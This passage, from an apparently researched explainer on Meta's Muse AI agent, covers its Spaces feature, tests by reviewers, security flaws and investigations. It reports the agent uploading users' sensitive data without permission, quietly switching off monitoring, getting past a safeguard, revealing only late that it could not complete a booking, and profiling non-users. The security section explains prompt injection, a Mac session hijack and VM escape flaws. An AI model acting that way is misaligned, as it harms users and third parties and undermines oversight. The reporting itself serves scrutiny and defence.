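To avoid this, the code has to treat "no data" differently from "no runs", which can be difficult. On an iPhone, Apple's Health app asks people to approve each type of data that another app wants to read. To protect their privacy, Apple doesn't tell the other app when they refuse, so the app just finds no data. If the runner turned off access by accident, a tracker that relied on Apple's Health app could wrongly show that she had stopped running.

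It is unclear whether Muse can read data from Apple's Health app. Keverenge wrote in September that Muse worked with health apps but didn't give a full list, and James mentions health services only as a group. On 8 September, the day Meta released Muse, Pennic (2026) reported in *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* that HealthEx had launched a connector for it. HealthEx supplies verified medical records, so its connector might help with blood test results, but a doctor's records wouldn't normally include exercise such as runs.

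### Illustration: a trip planner

In another hypothetical example, a couple from Boston are spending four days in Lisbon in March. One of them asks Muse for a planner with their flights, their hotel, a dinner with friends and a packing list. The bookings are in her email, and the dinner is in her calendar.

| Part of the planner | Access Muse needs | What Muse refreshes without being asked | What goes stale if the connection drops |
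| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights and hotel | Read the full text of her emails | New bookings, and changes that the airline or hotel sends by email | Departure times and booking details |
| Dinner with friends | Read her calendar | New, moved and cancelled events | The time and place of the dinner |
| Flights copied into her calendar, if she wants this | Change her calendar | The calendar entries | The entries, which keep the old flight times |
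| Packing list | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The planner needs access to much more than it shows. Muse can't get a departure time from an email's sender and subject, so it needs permission to read whole messages. With Outlook, that permission covers her entire mailbox, including emails from her bank and her doctor. She could paste the two confirmations into the chat and leave her email unconnected. Muse could still build the planner, but it wouldn't detect changes the airline made to the flight.

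Suppose she does connect her email, and that connection fails while the calendar still works. The airline then moves the flight home from 14:10 to 11:40 and emails her, but the planner still shows 14:10. On the same day, her friends move the dinner to eight o'clock, and the planner shows the new time. Because the dinner time updated, she may be less likely to suspect a problem than if nothing had changed for a week, and the couple could miss their flight.

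They could also miss it even if every connection works. If the airline emails at 7 a.m. on the day of the flight, a Space that refreshes once a day at 6 a.m. will not show the change until the next morning. An hourly refresh would show it by 8 a.m. Some news, such as a gate change, may appear only in the airline's app and not in her email or calendar.

林 notes that Meta didn't explain how Spaces warn users about a failed update or recover from one. This is somewhat worrying because the Meta employee's agent stopped watching for tickets. That agent was working in a browser before Meta released Spaces, so a Space with a prepared connector may do better. 林 recommends keeping the original information and manually checking important details, such as payments, delivery addresses and deadlines.

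Users can also ask Muse to show the time of the last successful update beside each source. A single time for the whole planner wouldn't help the couple, because calendar updates would keep that time recent even if another source was out of date. The code would need to record when data last arrived, or a failed attempt at six o'clock would look like an update.

### Editing, sharing and deleting

People can edit a Space directly or ask Muse to add a section or change how the Space looks or works. They can pin it to the sidebar, move it into the app's main tabs, hide it or choose when it appears. In Meta's example, weekend plans replace a weekly planner on Saturday. This customisation is much more definite than what the August reports described.

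A later refresh could undo a user's correction. If the woman going to Lisbon corrects the hotel's address in her planner, Muse may reread the old confirmation and put the wrong address back. Blake reports that edits stay in place, but doesn't say what happens when an edit differs from the source. 林 advises correcting mistakes at the source. The woman can do that in her own calendar but not in the hotel's email, so she should check that her correction is still there after a refresh.

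For now, only the person who made a Space can use it. Meta says it is "exploring ways" to let people share Spaces but has given no date. The restriction makes some of Meta's own examples less useful, since two people usually plan a wedding and both parents may want the school dashboard.

Sharing is complicated for Meta because a Space can contain information from its owner's private accounts. If the woman shared the trip planner with her partner, Meta would have to decide whether he could open the email a booking came from, whether his changes could alter her calendar, and what he should see after she disconnected her email.

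James found a skill called "share_ideas" in the September files, whose instructions mention an installation file packaged with a public page. Meta may have been working on a way for one person to publish an idea and another person's agent to rebuild it. That would avoid some of the privacy problems, because the second person would connect their own accounts, but James doesn't connect the skill with Spaces. The exported files also included tools for making PDFs and spreadsheets, so a user could probably ask Muse for a PDF of the itinerary to send, though it would not update when the flight changed.

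It is less clear how to delete a Space. Blake and 林 both write that users can hide one. Hiding a Space doesn't necessarily delete its data or stop it from refreshing. Meta didn't say how long it keeps the data in a Space. Deleting a Space, like disconnecting an app, might leave copies of its data in the chat or in the text files where, according to James, Muse stores its memory.

There appear to be no published hands-on tests of Spaces as of early December 2026, a month after the release. Reviews of Muse from before November are a poor substitute, partly because Meta began introducing specialised versions of its models in Muse at the same time as Spaces. Before relying on a Space, users can test it by connecting a calendar, asking for a small planner, moving an event and timing how long the planner takes to update. They can then disconnect the calendar, move the event again and see whether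 the planner shows a warning or still shows the old time.

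## What employees and reviewers found

Meta's employees used the agent for months before reviewers could. Reviewers have tested Spaces far less than the rest of Muse. Both groups found the agent useful for collecting and organising information. It was much less reliable when it had to stay logged in to a website or finish a purchase.

### The employees' posts

On the day of the launch, Paul reported on internal posts, seen by Reuters, in which Meta employees described how the agent had worked for them. Employees were still posting about problems that week. By then Meta had spent about five months making the product more secure, so the posts probably describe a version close to the one it released.

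One employee used Muse throughout a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia and found it so helpful with itineraries and ground transport that they called it "the third participant". The trip was a harder test than most reviewers set, but Paul doesn't say which apps Muse used, whether it paid for anything or how often the couple had to correct it.

The employee whose ticket monitor stopped refreshing after about 15 minutes also found that Muse sometimes switched the monitoring off "for no apparent reason", and concluded that it had "many failure modes that made it unreliable". A user who hears nothing from such a monitor will assume that no tickets have come up. Andrew Bosworth, by contrast, knew that something was wrong because he kept having to log in again.

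Some posts described Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. Others reported serious security flaws, including a case in which the agent got past a safeguard. Paul doesn't say what Muse uploaded or where it went, so it's hard to judge how serious the uploads were. Sending a passport number to the hotel the user is booking would be a much smaller mistake than posting it publicly.

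Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about these incidents. Vishal Shah, the vice president who disclosed the April delay, said the extra work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. Shah added that it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake". Shortly before the release, The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue* had described an extensive effort to make the agent safe.

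Meta may well have worked hard on safety and still released a product with these faults. Paul doesn't report the minimum requirements, so readers can't tell how many failures Meta was willing to accept.

The employees wrote for their colleagues, so they had less reason than Meta's executives to flatter the product. But their posts don't show how often Muse failed, because people are more likely to post about a honeymoon or a broken ticket monitor than about a calendar event it added correctly.

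### Getting started

Reviewers disagreed about how easy Muse was to set up. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve" after a few days of testing for Engadget. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, liked that a cartoon mascot introduces the agent's functions, so new users don't face an empty chat. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, praised the Ideas tab, which suggests tasks that seem to be based on the user's chats and connected services.

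Siegler's review also describes app connections that Meta's announcement left unclear. By 16 September, users could authorise a connection to Outlook, as they could with Gmail and Google's calendar, contacts and documents. Outlook is the only service from the August reports that a reviewer has described as available in Muse. On an iPhone, Muse could also bring in data from Apple's Health app and the user's calendar, contacts, reminders and smart-home devices, but it could not connect to iMessage, Apple's messaging service.

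PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* was much more critical of the set-up. Its testers had to authorise Gmail and Google Calendar separately, and Muse could not see their Amazon order history until they shared their login through a secure link. They wanted to reorder six rolls of toilet paper, which took less than 30 seconds when they did it themselves on Amazon.

Both descriptions can be right, because the app is easy to learn but giving it access to several accounts takes time. PYMNTS's comparison is slightly unfair to Muse, since people connect an account once and might then use the connection for months. Setup is only worth the time if the connection lasts and Muse can finish the order, which it failed to do in this case.

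Jonathan Bell wrote about Muse again in late November, after a couple of weeks with the agent, in *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (2026) for the design magazine Wallpaper*. Bell wrote that Muse has no purpose until the user has granted it many permissions, and described a general view that it will "happily create busywork around hitherto non-existent tasks".

### Email, calendars and searches

Muse's handling of email drew the most consistent praise. MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, an investment newsletter's account of the day after launch, is the most detailed of the tests. Its author connected four Gmail accounts to Muse, but had been able to connect only one to Claude or ChatGPT. Muse could search all four at once, for example for the flight ticket that would show the date of a 2023 move to California. The author also told Muse to pick out the most important emails at 5 a.m.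 every day and send a reminder at 6 p.m. about any that still needed a reply.

Radochia gets many emails from public relations agencies and wanted to find the ones that offered products to review. Muse found an important one that Radochia had missed. It also tracked which offers Radochia had answered and what the agencies wrote back.

In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Muse found a message that Lance Ulanoff had overlooked and drafted an email reply. Ulanoff edited the draft with Muse and then let Muse send it. Muse successfully completed this task, which is similar to the scheduling example at the start.

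The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) described tests by another writer, whom it did not name. Muse turned a cluttered inbox into a daily digest of important messages. It also read the writer's credit card statements and identified an unused subscription worth cancelling.

These results may look better than they are. People notice when Muse finds an important email or fails to complete a checkout, but they may never learn about an important email that it leaves out. Radochia knows that Muse found one message that a human had missed, but would have had to reread the whole inbox to find out how many messages both had missed.

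For a review in Lenny's Newsletter, which covers technology products, a writer named Claire had Muse manage a family calendar and produce a morning newsletter for the household. According to ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the review, Muse made well-structured PDFs without much prompting and identified scheduling conflicts.

Muse did less well when the relevant information was outside the accounts it could read. The writer in The News International's article wanted help with a Girl Scouts discussion in WhatsApp, but Muse could not see it. Users can message Muse in WhatsApp, but this doesn't give it access to their other chats there. That may surprise them, since Meta owns both Muse and WhatsApp.

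Radochia also used Muse to search for vintage electronics on eBay twice a day. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then told Muse to show only items in new or excellent condition with a fixed "Buy It Now" price, and to put the latest listings first. After that the searches worked well and replaced about 30 minutes of browsing each evening. A news digest also improved after a few exchanges.

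A bad list from a search like this wastes a minute of the user's time, and the next list can be better after a correction. If the agent made the same mistake in a purchase, the user might have to return a parcel.

Elton Jones was also enthusiastic in Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, and was surprised by how well Muse handled all ten. Reminders and alerts are useful, but they rarely require an agent to complete another company's checkout.

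### Purchases and bookings

MBI Deep Dives tried four errands that involved spending money. For a family trip, the author asked for an Airbnb near Mendocino, California, for eight adults from 26 to 31 December. Muse opened the site in its browser, filled in the details and returned several options in a long block of text. The author picked the first, and Muse went through the booking until Airbnb asked for payment.

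The author refused to pay, since this was only a test. Muse then said it could not have finished the booking anyway, because Airbnb requires an account and it didn't have the login. This would have been more useful to know before choosing a house. Muse also looked for the same house at a lower price on other sites and found two listings, but both were inactive.

For the second errand, a winter jacket, Muse suggested a discounted one from Patagonia, but when the author asked it to buy the jacket, it reported that the discount had ended. Muse's explanation was that it had used "a catalog search and wider web sweep". The author guessed that the price came from a product list that the shop updates only about once a day, which would explain why Muse found the jacket but gave an outdated price.

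Third, Muse found a men's deodorant on Amazon and asked the author to approve the payment. The deodorant would have arrived on 15 September, six days later. The author found the same product in Amazon's own app with two-day delivery and stopped the order.

The last errand was ordering dinner from DoorDash. Muse suggested healthy meals from Chipotle, and the author chose a bowl with chicken and black beans for pickup. Muse then needed to log in to DoorDash, and the author told it to use a Google account. The author confirmed the login when Google asked, but the process started over. After three rounds of what they called "log-in circular hell", the author gave up.

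The writer in The News International's article also ran into a Google login, on a school sign-up form. Google probably treats a browser on Meta's cloud computer as an unfamiliar device and asks for extra proof of identity. If so, Muse may have trouble with any site where the user normally signs in through Google, even if its OAuth connection to Gmail works.

On the same day as MBI Deep Dives, PYMNTS asked Muse to order toilet paper from Amazon, order a pizza from Domino's and book a table through the reservation service Resy. Muse completed none of these errands. PYMNTS blamed the logins, the separate connections and a failed checkout, and wrote that the agent's reasoning had little to do with the failures. Given Resy's stance on automated agents, the user could have lost their account even if the booking had succeeded.

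The unnamed writer's errands failed for more varied reasons. The payment page timed out while Muse was renewing a Girl Scouts membership. When Muse tried to book an annual medical check-up, it collected the writer's date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number, but it could not get past the insurance verification step and did not book the appointment.

The same writer wanted Muse to order cookies at a certain point in each menstrual cycle. Muse couldn't do this because period-tracking apps don't share their data with it. It did notice, before the order was canceled, that it had added an unwanted same-day delivery fee.

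These three accounts cover ten attempted purchases and bookings, and they don't report Muse completing any of them. This slightly overstates the failure rate, because MBI Deep Dives stopped the Amazon order at the last step and Muse might have finished it.

The Verge, a technology news site, had better results. AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out* summarised The Verge's hands-on review and concluded that shopping, email and trip planning had mostly worked. "Shopping" could mean that Muse found suitable products or that it also bought them. For example, MBI Deep Dives' search for a deodorant could fairly be described as having worked, even though the author ordered it without Muse.

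ClawBeat's two summaries of the Lenny's Newsletter review seem to conflict on shopping. ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026) described Muse as handling e-commerce smoothly, while the summary published five days later mentioned that Muse had trouble shopping in its browser. The later summary is more believable, because an AI-generated summary can easily present tasks the reviewer tried as successes but is less likely to include a made-up failure from an otherwise favourable review.

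MBI Deep Dives had seen similar problems with Instinct, a start-up's agent, which took an hour to answer the same Airbnb request and eight minutes for the DoorDash one. Muse was much faster, but the author still did not expect to use it for hotels, deliveries or shopping, because the companies' own apps were easier.

### When Muse asked for approval

Muse is supposed to stop before it spends money, and it did in the detailed tests, asking MBI Deep Dives to approve both the Airbnb and the Amazon payments. Radochia did not let Muse buy anything but noted that it stresses a human has the final say.

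The pause before the Amazon order gave the author time to open Amazon's app, repeat the search and catch the slow delivery. Someone who checked only the product and price, which were fine, would have accepted the order. If users have to repeat the search for every order, Muse saves them little time.

According to ClawBeat, the Lenny's Newsletter reviewer found that Muse asked for access to personal data only when a task needed it, confirmed what it had found, and asked for approval before acting. This was one person's experience, and the employees whose information Muse uploaded without permission had a different one. Muse may usually ask but sometimes fail to, and a short review could easily miss those failures.

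The reviewer also gave more detail than Meta's announcement about the activity feed, which logs the tools Muse uses, the scripts it runs and the individual steps it takes. ClawBeat doesn't say whether Muse writes these entries itself.

### Results by type of task

| Task | What worked | What failed or remained unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Sorting inboxes (MBI Deep Dives, Radochia, The News International); sending an edited reply (TechRadar) | Important messages that Muse leaves out are hard to notice |
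| Family plans | A morning newsletter that identified conflicts (ClawBeat) | A trampoline-park party and a discussion in WhatsApp (The News International) |
| Searches and monitoring | eBay listings and news, after corrections (Radochia) | A ticket monitor that stopped without warning (Paul) |
| Shopping | An Amazon order, up to the payment (MBI Deep Dives) | An outdated jacket price (MBI Deep Dives); an Amazon reorder (PYMNTS); regular cookies (The News International) |
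| Meals and restaurants | Suggestions from a menu (MBI Deep Dives) | A DoorDash login (MBI Deep Dives); a pizza and a restaurant table (PYMNTS) |
| Travel | Itineraries and transport for a honeymoon (Paul) | An Airbnb booking that needed an account (MBI Deep Dives) |
| Forms and appointments | Nothing completed | A school form, a membership renewal and a medical check-up (The News International) |
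| Health data | A comment on resting heart rate from Apple Health, with advice to sleep better (The News International) | Period-tracking apps don't share data with Muse (The News International) |

### How far the results apply to other users

There were few testers, and most of them write about technology or business for a living. They chose their own tasks, and each used a different standard of success. PYMNTS counted completed transactions, while Radochia asked whether Muse was worth keeping on a phone's home screen, so Muse could meet Radochia's standard and still fail PYMNTS's.

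The failures are also hard to interpret because the sample is small. If Muse could complete half of all errands like PYMNTS's, with chance deciding which, one in eight testers who tried three errands would see all three fail. If a single checkout fault caused all three failures, Meta could have fixed them all the next day.

Meta was changing the product quickly. In September alone it expanded the list of connections, added Spotify and introduced the small-business version, and by 22 October it had announced new models called Muse Wonder. Other companies' decisions also affected what Muse could do. Bode (2026) wrote in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess* that Amazon blocked Muse "immediately", but MBI Deep Dives got as far as an Amazon payment the day after the launch. A tester who repeated that order during the block would probably have failed regardless of Muse's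 abilities.

These reviews don't establish whether Muse improved. The harshest results come from its first eleven days, and Radochia and Tom's Guide were enthusiastic in October, but Radochia mainly asked Muse to read, search and report, which had also worked in September. Someone would have to try the pizza, the DoorDash order and the medical appointment again to show an improvement.

To test Muse systematically, testers would give it the same errands many times, from accounts with the same settings. They would count correct orders, wrong orders and approval requests, and time how long a person had to help. They would also plant important emails in an inbox and check how many Muse found. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published a test like this.

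The testers' use of the free allowance varied just as much. Free users get up to 100 million tokens a week. These are the short pieces of text that the language model processes, not the login tokens that connect apps. MBI Deep Dives used 81% of the allowance in about a day of heavy testing. Radochia used about 6% a day, or 42% a week, for regular email, news and eBay searches. This fits Meta's expectation that the free version will be enough for most people, but someone who often has Muse work through websites might run out.

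### Downloads and daily users

By 25 September, Muse had become the top free iPhone app in the United States (Azhar, 2026, *Your agent, whose interests?*). Sensor Tower, an app analytics company, estimated 10.9 million downloads in the first six weeks, more than 10.2 million of them in the United States. Scott (2026), in *Meta (NASDAQ: META), Yelp (NYSE: YELP), Snap … Race To Own The AI Agent Market*, relayed these figures from Yahoo Finance and added that only 11 other apps had ever reached 10 million American downloads within 40 days.

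Sensor Tower also estimated that Muse reached about 2.5 million daily users for the first time on 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier. That is roughly one daily user for every four downloads. This ratio only roughly shows how many people kept using Muse, because some people may download the app on two devices and others may use Muse on the web or in WhatsApp.

None of these figures measures completed tasks. A daily user may have only chatted with Muse, or may have tried and failed to log in to DoorDash. The daily user count can also miss useful work, because Muse can sort someone's inbox on a day when they don't open the app.

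According to PYMNTS, Zuckerberg expects Meta to earn money from completed purchases by taking "a very small cut of whatever the transaction is". Scott reports that an analyst at Deutsche Bank projected between $2.4 billion and about $36 billion in revenue from Muse by 2030. The higher figure is 15 times the lower one, so evidently the download numbers did not make it much easier to predict how much people will use Muse to buy things.

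DoorDash's count of orders from all outside agents, perhaps several hundred, is a more direct measure. The count dates from almost two weeks after Muse reached 2.5 million daily users.

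## What security and privacy specialists found

Security researchers were concerned about what Muse could do if someone other than its user controlled it, whereas reviewers mostly complained about errands it couldn't finish.

### One agent with many accounts

A thief who takes over someone's Muse agent can use every account connected to it, with all the permissions the user has granted, rather than just the one account a stolen password would open. Access to an inbox also gives the thief password-reset links for other accounts, and a calendar shows when the user will be away from home.

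An attacker who took over the app or login used to control Muse could give it commands that it would treat as the user's own. The attacker might also be able to approve the requests meant to stop a theft. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text in an email or web page that Muse mistakes for an instruction. The user still controls the app, so a request for approval to send an email or make a payment should appear on the user's screen.

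Sheasha explains that, to limit the damage from such attacks, Meta runs the agent in an isolated part of its cloud computer and keeps the credentials for connected services outside that part. Separate models check the main language model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection. When Muse contacts a connected service, Sentinel adds the real token only as the request leaves the computer, according to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). Someone who tricks Muse therefore shouldn't be able to copy the token and use it later.

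Sheasha says Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects the safety systems to make them much rarer and less harmful. Sheasha gives no error rate, so outsiders can't check that prediction.

### The flaw in the Mac app

On 17 September Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can use the computer's files, messages, notes and calendar with the user's permission. Four days later, Patrick Wardle disclosed a serious flaw in the Mac version. Wardle, who used to work for NASA and the US National Security Agency, founded the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that specialises in Apple device security.

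Malicious software already running on a user's Mac could exploit the flaw to take control of that person's Muse without any special permission from macOS. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. The software could reach the phone from the Mac because both devices were linked to the same agent.

Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix on 22 September. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs pointed out that the flaw was not a remote exploit, because the attacker needed software on the Mac first. Wardle noted that criminals can trick people into running such software.

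Singleton's distinction is important because malicious software on a computer can do plenty of damage without Muse. But a Mac normally asks its owner before a program reads things like the calendar, so an attacker who hijacked Muse could have used permissions the owner had granted only to Muse.

Columbus notes that the flaw did not defeat the protections on Meta's cloud computers. Those protections mainly limit the damage when something misleads the agent and are less useful against someone who controls the user's own app.

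### The flaw reported through the bug bounty

Meta learned of another flaw privately through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The Information reported this on 25 September, after reviewing an internal incident report. The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found* (2026), a Reuters story, says the flaw could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated cloud computer, which holds data such as emails and files. Reuters doesn't name the researcher who found it.

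Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. It responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. Reuters doesn't mention a fix to the software, though Meta may have made one. A warning helps only if the attack depends partly on what the user does, so the defence probably relied in part on users being careful. Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

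The bounty pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Meta ran it privately before the launch and opened it to everyone on 8 September. The amounts suggest that Meta considers such flaws serious. To judge how hard they are to find, outsiders would need to know how many people had tried and how many Meta had paid.

### Escapes from the cloud computer

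Meta offers the full $300,000 for a way to escape from a user's cloud computer into the company's own systems. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that this is the largest reward on Meta's bug bounty website. Each user's agent has a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated by software, and many of these can share one physical machine. Someone who escaped could reach the physical machine or other users' agents and the accounts connected to those agents.

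Meta's engineers found several flaws of this sort in the weeks before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user access sensitive internal Meta databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

In an internal post on 18 September, three Meta executives wrote that this work had begun on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out less than two weeks after the work began, so some of it probably continued while the public was connecting accounts. This is a little surprising, given that Meta had reportedly delayed the release in April to improve security. But at least one of the flaws was related to a weakness in Linux, the operating system these machines run, that only became known in July.

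An unnamed source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Internal documents Koebler saw support the account of the flaws, but the evidence for the breach prediction is much weaker because it comes from one person describing colleagues' opinions. Koebler notes that a security push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

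### The shared conversations

Real users' data leaked through Muse's feature for sharing conversations by web link. Researchers at the security company Claroc were able to open conversations from more than 6,800 of these links. The conversations contained loan applications, bank transactions, details of people's income and companies' revenue documents, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*. Claroc gathered the links with "one query," though it had expected the task to take real effort.

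News that Muse's chat-sharing feature had exposed private details came out on 20 October. Washenko (2026) reported the same day, in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, that Meta had suspended the feature. By then Muse had about 10.9 million downloads, or roughly 1,600 for every exposed link.

The users had chosen to share these conversations, but presumably with a colleague or relative, not strangers. Connected accounts probably made the leak worse, even though it didn't involve a faulty connector, because a conversation with an agent that reads bank statements is likely to include bank details. Seventeen days later, Meta released Spaces without a way to share them. The leak may have made Meta more cautious, but the company hasn't linked it to the lack of sharing.

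### Evidence of harm

None of the published accounts of the first three problems in the table describes an attacker using them against a real user. This is only weak evidence that no attacker did, because people whose emails leak often can't tell where the leak happened.

| Problem | Who could have exploited it | What they could have reached | Known effect on real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
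| Flaw in the Mac app | Someone with malicious software on the user's Mac | The user's agent and linked devices | None reported |
| Flaw reported through the bounty | An attacker, under conditions Meta hasn't published | One user's emails and files | None reported |
| Escapes from the cloud computer | A Muse user with the necessary skill | Meta's internal databases, and possibly other users' agents | None reported |
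| Shared conversations | Anyone who could find the links | Whatever the conversations contained | Researchers saw real users' financial details; it is unknown who else did |

The uploads of sensitive data that Meta's employees described before the launch were also a real loss of control over it, but they apparently resulted from mistakes by Muse rather than attacks.

### Meta's access and its record

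Some specialists would object to Muse even if it were never hacked. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quotes Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, who wrote in September, "I would not trust Meta with this level of access and control". He was referring to people's personal information and cited what he called Meta's problematic history of protecting it.

Zuckerberg replied that Meta had designed Muse "from the ground up for privacy and security". He cited the secure storage that keeps passwords and card details from the agent, and a future version, Muse Confidential VM, whose contents even Meta won't be able to access. The secure storage doesn't address Jarrow's concern, which is about Meta rather than the agent. Muse Confidential VM would come much closer to addressing it, but users have to trust Meta until it arrives.

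Meta's record gives some support to Jarrow's view that people should be wary of giving the company more data. In July 2024, the Texas Attorney General secured a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over its collection of Texans' facial-recognition data. That case concerned a different product, and a settlement is not a court's finding of guilt.

Wardle advised people not to install Muse because the access it needs could let attackers "invisibly hijack" their digital lives. Meta fixed the flaw he had found, but Muse still needs that access, and his objection applies to any agent with as much. A user who connects only a calendar has much less to lose from a future flaw than one who connects everything.

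Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, objects to the word "agent". Human agents, such as lawyers, usually have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, published on 2 October, she warns that the term may lead people to think Muse has a similar duty, which it doesn't. This could become important if Meta takes a cut of purchases, as Zuckerberg expects.

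Meta doesn't appear to have answered Schroeder directly. Its promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems addresses part of the worry about data collection, but doesn't commit Meta to choosing the best shop for the user.

### Other people's data

On 6 October, Booth (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* that Muse's internal instructions have it map users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. A user's inbox contains information about everyone who has written to them.

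WIRED published similar findings, based on instructions that the independent researcher Karan Joshi and specialists at The Future Society had obtained. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) says the instructions call for hourly updates to these profiles. According to InternetUA's *Досьє на кожного* (2026), a page can include:

- where the person lives, their job, and their birthday and other important dates
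- subjects they often discuss with the user, and past conflicts
- how close the two are
- ways to strengthen the relationship, such as a reason to call or an idea for a gift

Many users would welcome some of this, because an agent that remembers a sister's birthday and nut allergy is more helpful than one that has to ask each time. But the sister may never have heard of Muse, and she might not want it to keep a summary of an old argument.

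Meta told WIRED that Muse uses only public sources and information that users voluntarily share with it. The company also said that the pages stay on the user's own cloud computer, where other people's agents can't reach them, and that users can clear the agent's memory at any time. These safeguards give some control to the user but none to the sister.

Booth also reported that Muse shares anonymised insights across its system. This may be compatible with Meta's reply if the pages stay where they are and only general lessons are shared. But removing names doesn't always hide who someone is. For example, a note about the only dentist in a small town would still identify that person.

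Like the files James exported, the instructions are good evidence of what Meta told Muse to do. They don't show how complete or accurate the pages are in practice.

What Muse knew unsettled some of Meta's own employees. One reported that it had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). Encryption protects a message as it travels between devices but doesn't hide it from software that can read it on the recipient's device, which may be how Muse learned of this one.

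### What employers can see

An employee can also connect Muse to a company's data without telling the company. Columbus, writing for VentureBeat, found that Muse gives each user a record of its actions but gives employers no central view of what it can access. VentureBeat found no administrator console, no way to export activity to security monitoring systems, and no link to tools that stop confidential data from leaving a company, either in Meta's launch documentation or in the version it tested. Meta did not respond to VentureBeat before publication.

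If an employee connects a work mailbox to Muse through OAuth, the company's administrators can usually find the permission in their email system. But if the employee gives Muse an API key, as Bland's customers can, there is no OAuth permission to find, so security staff would need to check the logs of the service that issued the key for new keys and unusual activity.

To see what an employee could build, VentureBeat gave Muse seven requests in ordinary language. The first, 79 words long, produced a working app for tracking business deals. Later requests added data analysis and a way to import and check files. VentureBeat ran this test more than six weeks before Meta released Spaces, so it supports James's evidence that Muse could already build apps in September.

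VentureBeat also connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet, and Muse added a row in nine seconds. The testers used a personal account, so they couldn't tell whether a company's security tools would have detected this. Columbus says the tests didn't reveal a leak or show how many employees use Muse this way. The article came out a week before Muse for Small Business did, and it is unconfirmed whether Meta has since added controls for administrators.

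### Official inquiries

On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that the announcement didn't name the other states. The investigation will consider whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure.

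Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which lets a state obtain a company's records before deciding whether to sue. According to MadRobot, the demand covers all of Meta's records on its use of Muse users' data and on any page Muse creates "for every person in the user's life". It also covers use by minors and how well Meta checks ages, since Muse is only for adults. Meta has 30 days to respond, until about 23 December.

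The phrase about a page for every person matches the instructions that WIRED reported, so the investigation appears to have started from press coverage. The allegation that Muse exposed bank balances probably came from press coverage too. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* links the allegation to shared conversations, which suggests it refers to Claroc's discovery and not to Muse showing one user another's balance unprompted. The station also mentions reports that Muse may read emails and texts without permission. Meta's documents could help settle these questions, but the demand is not a finding that Meta did anything wrong.

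Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two Democratic senators are investigating whether Meta's glasses capture sensitive images without consent and whether the company uses those images to train its AI. That inquiry, from late October, is not about Muse. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether regulators outside the United States have opened inquiries into Muse or received formal complaints about it.
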